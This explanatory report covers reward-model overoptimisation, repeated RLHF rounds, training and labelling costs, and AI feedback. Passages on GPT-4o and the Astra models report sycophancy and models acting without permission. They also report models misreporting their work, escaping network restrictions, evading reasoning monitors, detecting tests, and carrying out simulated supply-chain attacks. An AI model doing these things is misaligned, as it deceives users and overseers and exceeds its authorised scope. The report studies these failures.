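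They call an assistant *representative* if the average value that people in the population place on it differs from the reward model's estimate by no more than $\varepsilon$. Training is *tractable* if the data and computation it needs grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision required. An assistant is *robust* if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its average value to people stays above some minimum even when circumstances change or someone attacks it.

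The definition of representativeness doesn't capture what the word suggests. It concerns only whether the developer has estimated an average correctly. An assistant that delights 60% of people and disgusts 40% passes, provided that the reward model predicts the average. Estimating such an average is also cheap. For a value between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.01, which is the precision the paper asks for, about 9,600 randomly chosen people are enough for one assistant, whether they come from a city or from the whole world. (Training takes more, because the developer has to estimate the value of many possible assistants.)

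The range given for current practice doesn't match published programmes. Llama 2 alone used 1.4 million comparisons, over 100 times the top of the range. The error may come partly from the symbol $m$, which Sahoo and colleagues use for the number of comparisons in one place and the number of annotators in another. They put the usual number of annotators at about 1,000, which is too high for InstructGPT's 40 contractors and too low for HelpSteer3's 6,400 annotators. They also describe annotators as mostly Western, which InstructGPT's survey doesn't support.

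Sahoo and colleagues don't derive the figure of 10 to 100 million. If each question went to 385 people in each of 30 groups, 10 million judgements would cover about 870 questions and 100 million about 8,700, and a developer might well want to ask that many. At five minutes each, 10 million judgements take about 420 full-time equivalents, and 100 million take about 4,200. At $1.40 of labour per comparison, they would cost $14 million to $140 million. That is expensive, but a leading laboratory could afford it, so the number alone doesn't show that representation is intractable.

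The claim of intractability rests on a different number, the computation needed for representation and robustness together. The paper says this grows as $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of context that affect people's judgements. Fifty yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is a child or the topic is medical, form about $10^{15}$ combinations, and nobody could collect judgements for each. This matters only if what people want in one combination reveals nothing about what they want in another. If each feature just made an answer somewhat better or worse, a reward model would have 50 quantities to learn. Adding an effect for every pair of features would bring that to 1,275. Human preferences are surely messier than this, but reward models work only because similar cases get similar judgements.

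The paper states its bound without a full proof. In the fuller version, the bound is divided by $n$, which elsewhere stands for the size of the population, so read literally, a larger population would make the problem easier. The paper is also inconsistent about robustness. It defines robustness in terms of a random disturbance, but its argument for intractability requires the assistant to withstand the worst possible one, which is much harder. Sahoo and colleagues concede that their "complexity sketches" may overstate the difficulty in particular cases, and that they have no measurements of where existing models stand.

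They also write that corrupting about 5% of annotations makes robustness collapse, but this doesn't happen with a simple majority vote. If saboteurs replaced 5% of a cohort that was split 60 to 40 and all voted for the less popular answer, the split would become 57 to 43. The majority would change only if the original split was closer than about 53 to 47. Saboteurs could do more harm by concentrating on a rare topic that few annotators had judged, which is a reason to have several people judge such topics.

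The paper suggests questioning people mainly where their values differ, which would reduce the cost considerably. Suppose 30 groups disagree on only 100 of 1,000 questions. Asking 385 people from every group about those 100, and 385 people in total about each of the other 900, takes 1.5 million judgements instead of 11.6 million. The developer would first need a pilot study to find the divisive questions, and a small pilot could miss a question that divides only one small group from the rest.

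## Why training has to be repeated

Annotators, however many there are, judge answers from one particular model. Training on their judgements changes the model, which then writes different answers that nobody has judged. This is the main reason developers collect feedback more than once. They also repeat training for reasons that have little to do with annotators, so a count of "training runs" combines runs done for different reasons.

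### What counts as another run

A *round* is one cycle of collecting fresh feedback and training on it, so every round needs new judgements.

A developer can rerun training with changed settings without collecting new data. The rerun might use a stronger drift penalty or a different *random seed*, the number that fixes the order of the examples and other arbitrary choices. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company often tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combines them into one updated model. A single release may therefore involve many runs that nobody outside the company hears about.

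Training again on old data is a poor substitute for collecting new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained one reward model with four passes over a set of comparisons and another with a single pass over four times as many comparisons. The extra passes did not improve the quality of the answers the reward model selected, but the extra comparisons improved it substantially.

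Developers also rerun a training stage after finding a fault in the finished model. The amount of human work depends on the fault. Lowering the weight on one kind of reward may be enough if it was set too high, but if annotators never saw the kind of answer that goes wrong, somebody has to write or judge examples of it.

A change to the corpus can require a new pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, had to train from scratch to compare filtered with unfiltered models. The developer must then repeat post-training as well, because the earlier post-training adjusted the model being replaced. The old moderation labels may still be usable, but comparisons between the old model's answers may be a poor fit for the new one. A single release can combine changes to pretraining and post-training. OpenAI credits the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026,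 to improvements ranging from the makeup of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

### How a reward model wears out

Measuring what happens as an assistant trains against a reward model would take many human judgements. To avoid that expense, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They treated its scores as the true quality of an answer and called it the "gold" model. They used 90,000 of the 100,000 pairs of answers it labelled to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained an assistant against a smaller model and tracked how both that model and the gold model scored its answers.

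The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the assistant and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality closely followed

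$$\text{quality} = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

Here $a$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ how fast the reward model becomes misleading as the assistant moves away. Without a drift penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ is roughly proportional to that number.

Quality peaks where $\ln d = a/b - 1$ and returns to its starting level where $\ln d = a/b$. For any $a$ and $b$, the whole gain is gone once $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, quality peaks at 3.1 when $d$ is about 10, and the gain is gone when $d$ reaches about 28. At $d = 5$, the assistant already has 84% of the peak gain, so a developer who stops too early loses less than one who stops much too late.

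Gao and colleagues use answer length to explain the fall. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparisons that trained the reward model. The reward model learns to reward length, and the assistant's answers grow until they are longer than any the annotators saw. By then the extra words are padding, but the score still goes up. Gao and colleagues expect failures of this kind to cause most of the decline. Random noise in the reward model makes the true gain smaller than the gain in score, but if the noise follows a bell curve, it can't by itself make quality fall.

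A drift penalty didn't solve the problem in these experiments. It worked like stopping early: the assistant settled closer to its starting point, but at any given distance its answers were no better than without the penalty. (The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.)

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4 to judge how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers. The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the rise and fall in win rates is better established than the exact formula.

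### A bigger batch or a fresh one

Buying more comparisons at the outset helps, but the returns diminish quickly, so it may not spare a developer further rounds. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that all of them improved with more data after that.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out a limit. In their simplified model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the developer has $M$ comparisons to help it choose among them. The average gain is then at most

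$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the divergence the developer allows and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would raise the limit from 4.9 to 5.4 standard deviations, or 9%. If only one answer in a thousand were relevant, it would rise by 20%.

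The same formula suggests training until the divergence reaches a level that grows roughly with $\ln(pM)$. Stopping sooner wastes some of the data, and going further risks overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's general shape using up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators. The shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

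This limit assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing the quality of the answers. That assumption fails in later rounds, because the answers come from an assistant that has already improved. The slow growth for a single batch is therefore an argument for spreading the same budget over several rounds, though the theorem doesn't show how much better that would be.

Lambert calls feedback *on-policy* when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means data from the latest version of the model, but language model developers use it more loosely. On-policy comparisons help because they include the new model's characteristic mistakes. If that model pads its answers, annotators can reject the padded ones, and the next reward model learns where extra length stops being useful.

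Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If the developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the result is

$$\text{quality} = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k).$$

The table gives the outcome for the same illustrative values, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$.

| Distance $d$ | One reward model | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
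| 10 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 10.3 |
| 28 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| 40 | −4.3 | 4.1 | 12.4 |

Two rounds move the peak from about 10 to about 21 and double its height, and four rounds double both again. Real training can't keep this up. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, and since both depend on the amount of data, each round would need about as many fresh comparisons as the first. The formula also predicts an impossibly steep improvement at very short distances, so cutting the training into ever smaller steps would eventually stop helping. Gao and colleagues did not test repeated rounds and left them to future research.

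On-policy data is popular, but Lambert writes that the need for it is not well documented. He cites research in which it worked better than popular public datasets that mix answers from many models, and notes that the developers of early versions of Claude and of Llama 2 found several stages of training useful. Comparisons become outdated when the model changes, but developers can reuse written examples because these train the base model directly and don't involve comparing its answers.

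### Rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic adopted this approach early. Bai and colleagues describe how the company updated its reward models and assistant roughly every week with new comparisons. This suited its small group of regular workers, who were available each week. A developer that relied on thousands of occasional annotators would have to recruit them again for every new version of the model.

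Meta trained successive RLHF versions of Llama 2 as its 14 weekly batches of comparisons arrived. There weren't necessarily 14 rounds of training, because a developer can train on several batches at once.

More recent disclosures give fewer details. In May 2025 OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in the year since its launch. That is about one every ten weeks, and each involved new post-training. Annotators did not necessarily compare a fresh set of answers each time, because OpenAI took its written examples from both people and existing models, and based its rewards on several criteria, including whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users.

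### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of those updates, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

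OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something in the answer was wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

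Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To find out which ones mattered, OpenAI could have retrained the model with one change left out at a time, but that might miss an interaction among several changes. Testing every combination would take 32 training runs for five changes and 1,024 for ten.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but their worries were more about tone than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

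Running the same training again would probably have produced another sycophantic model, which would have passed the same tests. OpenAI removed the sycophancy by going back to an older model. It said it would add evaluations for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The lasting correction was therefore to the tests, and further training could target sycophancy only after they had changed.

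### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI found a different fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests showed that the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

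The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which is giving up when a task gets difficult. The two results may be connected. An agent that pushes through obstacles will sometimes push through one the user put there on purpose, and Jain said the balance was hard to find. In such a case, another training run may only replace one fault with the other.

A gain in one version does not necessarily carry over to the next. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but GPT-6.1 then fell short in this area. The reported improvement in GPT-6 Astra also depends on the test. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations.

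OpenAI did not give up on the work behind GPT-6.1. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate what had caused the decline while it went on refining the underlying model. (OpenAI also stopped a training run on 20 September, after an agent got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. That was a separate incident with a different model.)

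A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had by then cut off the models' internet access and resumed the training it paused after the September incident.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the safety report that OpenAI published with the new model. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, it doesn't show how much OpenAI had reduced the problem since GPT-6.1. OpenAI found the new model good enough to release, but that doesn't mean it had removed the fault.

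The safety report also describes more signs that GPT-6.2 could tell when it was being tested. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argues that OpenAI is losing ground if scores stay level while tests become more misleading. Nobody has measured how much this awareness raised GPT-6.2's scores. But a developer that repeats training until a model passes can't be sure whether it has corrected the model's behaviour in general or only during tests.

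### Faults that annotators share

Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model that mispredicts annotators' preferences, but they don't help when annotators consistently prefer the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues distinguish these two sources of overoptimisation and note that their experiments cover only the first, because they defined the gold model's scores as the truth. Their example of the second is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More feedback from people watching from the same angle would presumably have rewarded the same behaviour.

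Repeated rounds can make a bias that annotators share worse. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer a flattering answer to an equally informative plain one. If the drift penalty $\beta$ is 0.5 and the developer measures drift from the latest model in each round, every round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $1.5^{1/0.5}$, or 2.25. An assistant that flattered users 10% of the time at the start would do so 20% of the time after one round, 36% after two and 74% after four. Always measuring drift from the original model would keep the figure at 20%, but would also limit improvements that the developer wants.

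Lambert lists several such biases, including a liking for long answers, certain formatting and answers that begin well. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than flattery, which reflects human weaknesses that the instructions to annotators often don't cover. But even the length bias is hard to correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a length correction to the training objective did not cure overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models allowed less drift relied more on length.

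A more diverse cohort won't necessarily help, because people from very different groups can share a bias. The participants from 52 countries who judged models trained on PRISM's ratings also favoured longer and more flattering replies.

Changing what annotators do may work better than asking them again. Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, who worked on the overoptimisation study, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. A different judge has less reason to favour answers that agree with the prompt's writer. But separating the jobs is impractical in a conversation of several turns, because someone must choose an answer at each step before the conversation can continue.

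A developer can also test for a known bias by showing annotators pairs of answers that differ only in flattery or only in length. If 60% of them choose the flattering version, the developer knows roughly how much to subtract from the scores. Somebody has to think of the bias before it can be tested this way. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time before the April update, but the tests a model had to pass still didn't include one for it.

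## What repeated training costs

The cost of another attempt depends mainly on how far back the developer has to go. With $P$ pretraining runs and $R$ rounds of post-training, the bill is

$$\text{total} = P\,c_{\text{pre}} + R\,(L + C + E),$$

where $c_{\text{pre}}$ is the cost of one pretraining run, and $L$, $C$ and $E$ are what each round costs in labels, compute (mostly the rent of processors) and evaluation.

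Suppose pretraining costs $50 million and a round costs $1.5 million: $500,000 for labels, $700,000 for compute and $300,000 for evaluation. One pretraining run and five rounds then cost $57.5 million, of which the rounds account for $7.5 million. A sixth round would add less than 3% to that total, while a second pretraining run would add 87% and require repeating at least some of the rounds on the new model. A badly chosen pretraining filter is therefore much more expensive to fix than a badly written instruction to annotators.

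### Post-training's share of the compute

A round of training on human feedback used to take very little compute compared with pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs $10^{15}$ calculations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, according to Ouyang and colleagues, while InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and its reinforcement learning 60. OpenAI could have repeated the reinforcement learning about 60 times with the compute of one pretraining run. These figures leave out the reward model, which *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts at about 0.2% of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, money spent on this kind of training did more good than money spent on larger models.

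Reasoning models have raised post-training's share of training. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) report the processor time used to train an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model built on the same base. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports how many days each stage took for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The last column estimates the cost of repeating post-training five times, based on each share and the illustrative $50 million pretraining run. It excludes labels and separate evaluation.

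| Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Share | Five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 65 | 1.8% | $4.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,783,000 processor-hours | 5,000 | 0.2% | $0.4 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,783,000 processor-hours | 147,000 | 5.3% | $13 million |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | about 47 days | about 9 days | 19% | $48 million |

For a later model, DeepSeek budgeted more than 10% of the pretraining cost for post-training, which would make five repeats cost over $25 million.

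The nine days in the Olmo row include repeated runs, so a single pass takes less time. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates (settings for how far each step moves the parameters) at the same time, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. Evaluating and merging the results took about 12 hours more. The team says theory is a poor guide to the right settings, particularly for reinforcement learning, so it has to find them by experiment for each base model. Trying another learning rate requires no new labels.

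Training Olmo 3 took about 56 days in total on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. That doesn't include developing the recipe, which the team did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price.

More reinforcement learning isn't always a good use of money. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning in different ways. When the starting model was weak, spending most of the budget on pretraining gave the best results. Once it was strong enough, it was better to spend a larger share on reinforcement learning. But among the larger models, further reinforcement learning hardly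 improved the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes reduced it. A developer whose model can't do a task at all may therefore have to return to pretraining, which is expensive.

### What the $294,000 for R1 leaves out

DeepSeek's figures have caused much confusion. CTV News reported that R1 cost $294,000 to train, far less than the figures reported for American rivals. That amount covers R1's 147,000 processor-hours at $2 each, but not the pretraining of its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which brings the total to about $5.9 million.

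More than two thirds of the $294,000 went on R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained before R1. Training R1 cost $82,000, and preparing its written examples cost $10,000. The total excludes any payments to people and the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on different processors. The V3 figure also excludes earlier research and experiments.

The analysts at SemiAnalysis were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. They note that a team took several months to develop one of its innovations, a more efficient attention mechanism. The $500 million isn't the cost of V3, because a company uses its processors for years and for many models. The $5.9 million is a fair estimate of the processor rent for repeating DeepSeek's successful runs, but not of what it cost to develop the training method.

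### The runs that nobody releases

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated how much of OpenAI's 2024 spending went on finding training recipes. It started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion and total research and development spending at $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the released versions of models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

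The final training runs cost about $500 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put their share of R&D compute spending at 9.6%.

Both halves of the estimate are uncertain. The investor documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 processors, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. For the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed 1% to 30% of the base models' compute. Even at $1.2 billion, GPT-4.5 would account for only 24% of the $5 billion. Spreading the research cost over three years instead of two would lower the overall share from 9.6% to about 8%.

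Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The article gives processor efficiency during reinforcement learning as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that stage cost at least twice as much.

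The other 90% of OpenAI's spending paid for small experiments, synthetic data and basic research as well as failed attempts at a product, and nobody outside the company knows the proportions. The remaining $4.5 billion is therefore an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on repeated runs. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave processors idle more often.

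The 2024 split may no longer hold. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, and that the company committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly triple its total compute budget for 2025. The total includes running models for customers, so spending on training may have grown faster or slower than the total.

### Whether labels cost more than compute

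Each round of training requires paying for both labels and compute. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total 2024 revenue of labelling companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor with the compute cost of the final training runs for leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. The labelling companies' revenue was about 3.1 times as large.

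The revenue total includes work for every customer and purpose, including models that nobody released, while the compute total covers only the successful run for each model. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they leave out research and the cost of building data centres. If final runs account for about a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI, labels that cost 3.1 times as much as the final runs would cost about 31% as much as all research compute. Similarly, OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research compute in 2024, almost six times Scale's revenue of about $870 million that year.

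Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. But an extra $99 million can't increase a total that includes Scale's $870 million anywhere near 88-fold. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, and it is unsuitable for forecasting spending.

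Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend on assumed prices. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, took about $500,000 of compute to train on roughly 140,000 samples. At $100 a sample, human labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. MiniMax didn't report that price, and Zhu and Kang note that samples taken from another model would cost less. Labels would cost more than the compute at any price above $3.57 a sample. An ordinary comparison, at around $1.40 in labour, costs less than that, and a problem that takes a specialist an hour to write costs far more. For SkyRL-SQL, a small model that writes database queries, the compute cost $360, and Zhu and Kang estimate that 600 labels would cost $60,000. The compute was so cheap that almost any paid human work would cost more.

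Labels can easily cost more than compute in a round of post-training, especially when specialists write them. But the evidence doesn't show that they cost more than all the compute a laboratory pays for to develop a model.

### If the writers of the corpus were paid

The labour cost is much larger if it includes the work of the people who wrote the pretraining text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch, assuming a writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour. Their estimates were 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models.

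Under the same assumptions, writing a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, or about 11.25 trillion words, would take 6.25 billion hours, or more than three million full-time equivalents. It would cost about $24 billion, 480 times the illustrative $50 million for pretraining.

Kandpal and Raffel use their estimate to argue that developers ought to compensate writers, hence the "should" in their title. The estimate is best read as a measure of how much unpaid work a model draws on. The cost of replacing a text doesn't measure what its author lost when a developer copied it, since the author can still sell it or post it. Nor does it measure what the text is worth to the developer, who would do without most forum posts if each one had to be paid for at the cost of the time it took to write. On the other hand, $3.85 an hour is far too little for a textbook or a scientific paper. If developers did pay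 for the texts, they would not have to pay again for each training run unless the licence charged by use.

### Labels that can serve again

The same distinction between paying once and paying every time applies to annotators' work. The identity charges $L$ in every round, but only some labels go stale:

| Kind of label | What makes it go out of date |
|---|---|
| Moderation labels | a change in the categories, or new kinds of harmful text |
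| Written answers | a change in the style or standard the developer wants |
| Comparisons | a new model whose answers differ from those compared |
| Rubrics and checkable problems | a model that already does them all well |

Most of the labels a developer has to buy again are therefore comparisons. If only two of the five illustrative rounds need fresh comparisons, the other three cost $1 million each, and the total falls from $7.5 million to $6 million.

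A problem with a checkable answer stops being useful for training once a model solves it on every attempt. The answer is still correct, but all the attempts earn the same reward, so training has no better attempts to reinforce. The developer then needs harder problems, which cost more to write.

### The price of testing diversity

Knowing what a run costs makes it possible to price an experiment on whether diverse annotators produce a better model. Comparing six cohorts, with three random seeds for each, takes 18 training runs. The developer needs only six sets of labels, because the three runs for a cohort can share its judgements. At 10,000 comparisons per cohort and $1.40 each, labels cost $84,000. Compute depends on the size of the model and the stage:

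| What the developer repeats | Compute per run | 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small open model (illustrative) | $100 | $1,800 |
| Training on the scale of R1's own | $82,000 | $1.5 million |
| Pretraining on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | $100 million |
| Pretraining at $50 million (illustrative) | $50 million | $900 million |

Labels cost 47 times as much as compute with a small model, but in the second row compute costs nearly 18 times as much as labels. The last two rows apply only if the cohorts moderate the pretraining corpus, because the developer then has to pretrain a model on each cohort's version. Hardly anyone would pay for the last experiment, although a university could pay for the first.

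Three seeds may also be too few. If models trained on the same labels typically differ by 2 points because of the seed, the margin of error on the gap between two cohorts is about 3.2 points. The gaps that Ali and colleagues measured between models trained on different groups were only 3.5 to 4.9 points. Ten seeds would reduce the margin to about 1.8 points, but would take 60 runs. More seeds wouldn't show how much the result depends on which people happened to join each cohort. The developer would have to recruit more than one cohort of the same kind, and pay for their labels, to measure that.

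Testing reward models is cheaper than testing whole assistants. Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's annotators into five groups, then trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group in turn with three random seeds. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Any one group's judgements were thus largely predictable from the others'. But all the annotators had passed the same screening, which selected partly for agreement with the researchers, so a more varied cohort might well have shown a larger drop.

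A laboratory with a very large model would sensibly compare cohorts on small models, then use a few larger runs to check whether the differences persist. If the differences shrink or reverse as models get larger, the small experiments, though inexpensive, will have been misleading about the large model.

### The cost of waiting

Repeated training also takes time. If every round needed a separate six-week vendor contract, data delivery alone would take 30 weeks for five rounds. A developer can shorten this by training on early batches while later ones arrive, as Meta did for Llama 2.

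Delay can cost more than the labels. At $2 per processor-hour, a 1,024-processor cluster like Olmo 3's costs about $49,000 a day. Leaving it idle for six weeks would cost $2.1 million, four times the price of a $500,000 labelling contract. Most developers would use the processors for other work, but technical faults can waste time even on a busy cluster. Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to such faults.

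For a company with competitors, releasing a model late may do more harm than the expense of further training. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. Scaling up post-training further would have taken more time, and OpenAI was probably unwilling to wait because of market pressure. A developer in that position may stop after fewer rounds than it could afford.

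## How far AI feedback replaces annotators

*AI feedback* means judgements made by a language model in place of an annotator. A model can compare two answers in seconds for a few cents, so a developer may not have to wait for annotators. If the model's judgements are good enough, training doesn't need a large workforce, however many comparisons it takes, and another round costs little more than the computation.

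### Constitutional AI

In an early version of this idea, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels identifying harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles for each of the method's two stages and called these principles a constitution. They acknowledge that they chose the principles ad hoc, for research.

The first stage starts with an assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it complies with harmful requests. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The developer then has the same model criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. In the new answer, the model describes getting into the neighbour's wifi as an invasion of privacy and advises against it. After four revisions, each with its own principle, the developer fine-tunes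 a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model receives both answers and a principle, such as to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. Its probability $p$ for answer A becomes the label, and the reward model minimises

$$-p\ln\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\ln\sigma(-\Delta),$$

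where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. If $p$ is 0.8, the best gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. A label of 1 would push the gap up without limit, which may be why all-or-nothing labels worked much worse. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, it became almost certain of every choice. The team then had to limit its probabilities to between 40% and 60% to keep the assistant from giving extreme answers. From there, training continues as in RLHF.

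This method needed far fewer human labels than before, but still many. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied 43% of the comparisons. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and made over 18,000 comparisons to test the resulting models.

In those tests, crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison wasn't quite fair to the human labels, because the annotators who made them had often rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the new tests had instructions to prefer answers in which the assistant explained its objection. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better instructions, which a developer could also give to human annotators. After too much training, the new assistant also added stock phrases such as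 "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

### The same task with human and AI labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained one set of reward models on existing human comparisons and another on the same pairs of answers labelled by PaLM 2, then trained assistants against each. Human evaluators compared the assistants' answers with those of a baseline that had no reinforcement learning. For harmlessness, the evaluators instead marked each answer as harmful or harmless, and they marked 64% of the baseline's answers as harmless.

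| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers judged harmless | 76% | 88% |
| Human choices the reward model predicted: summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
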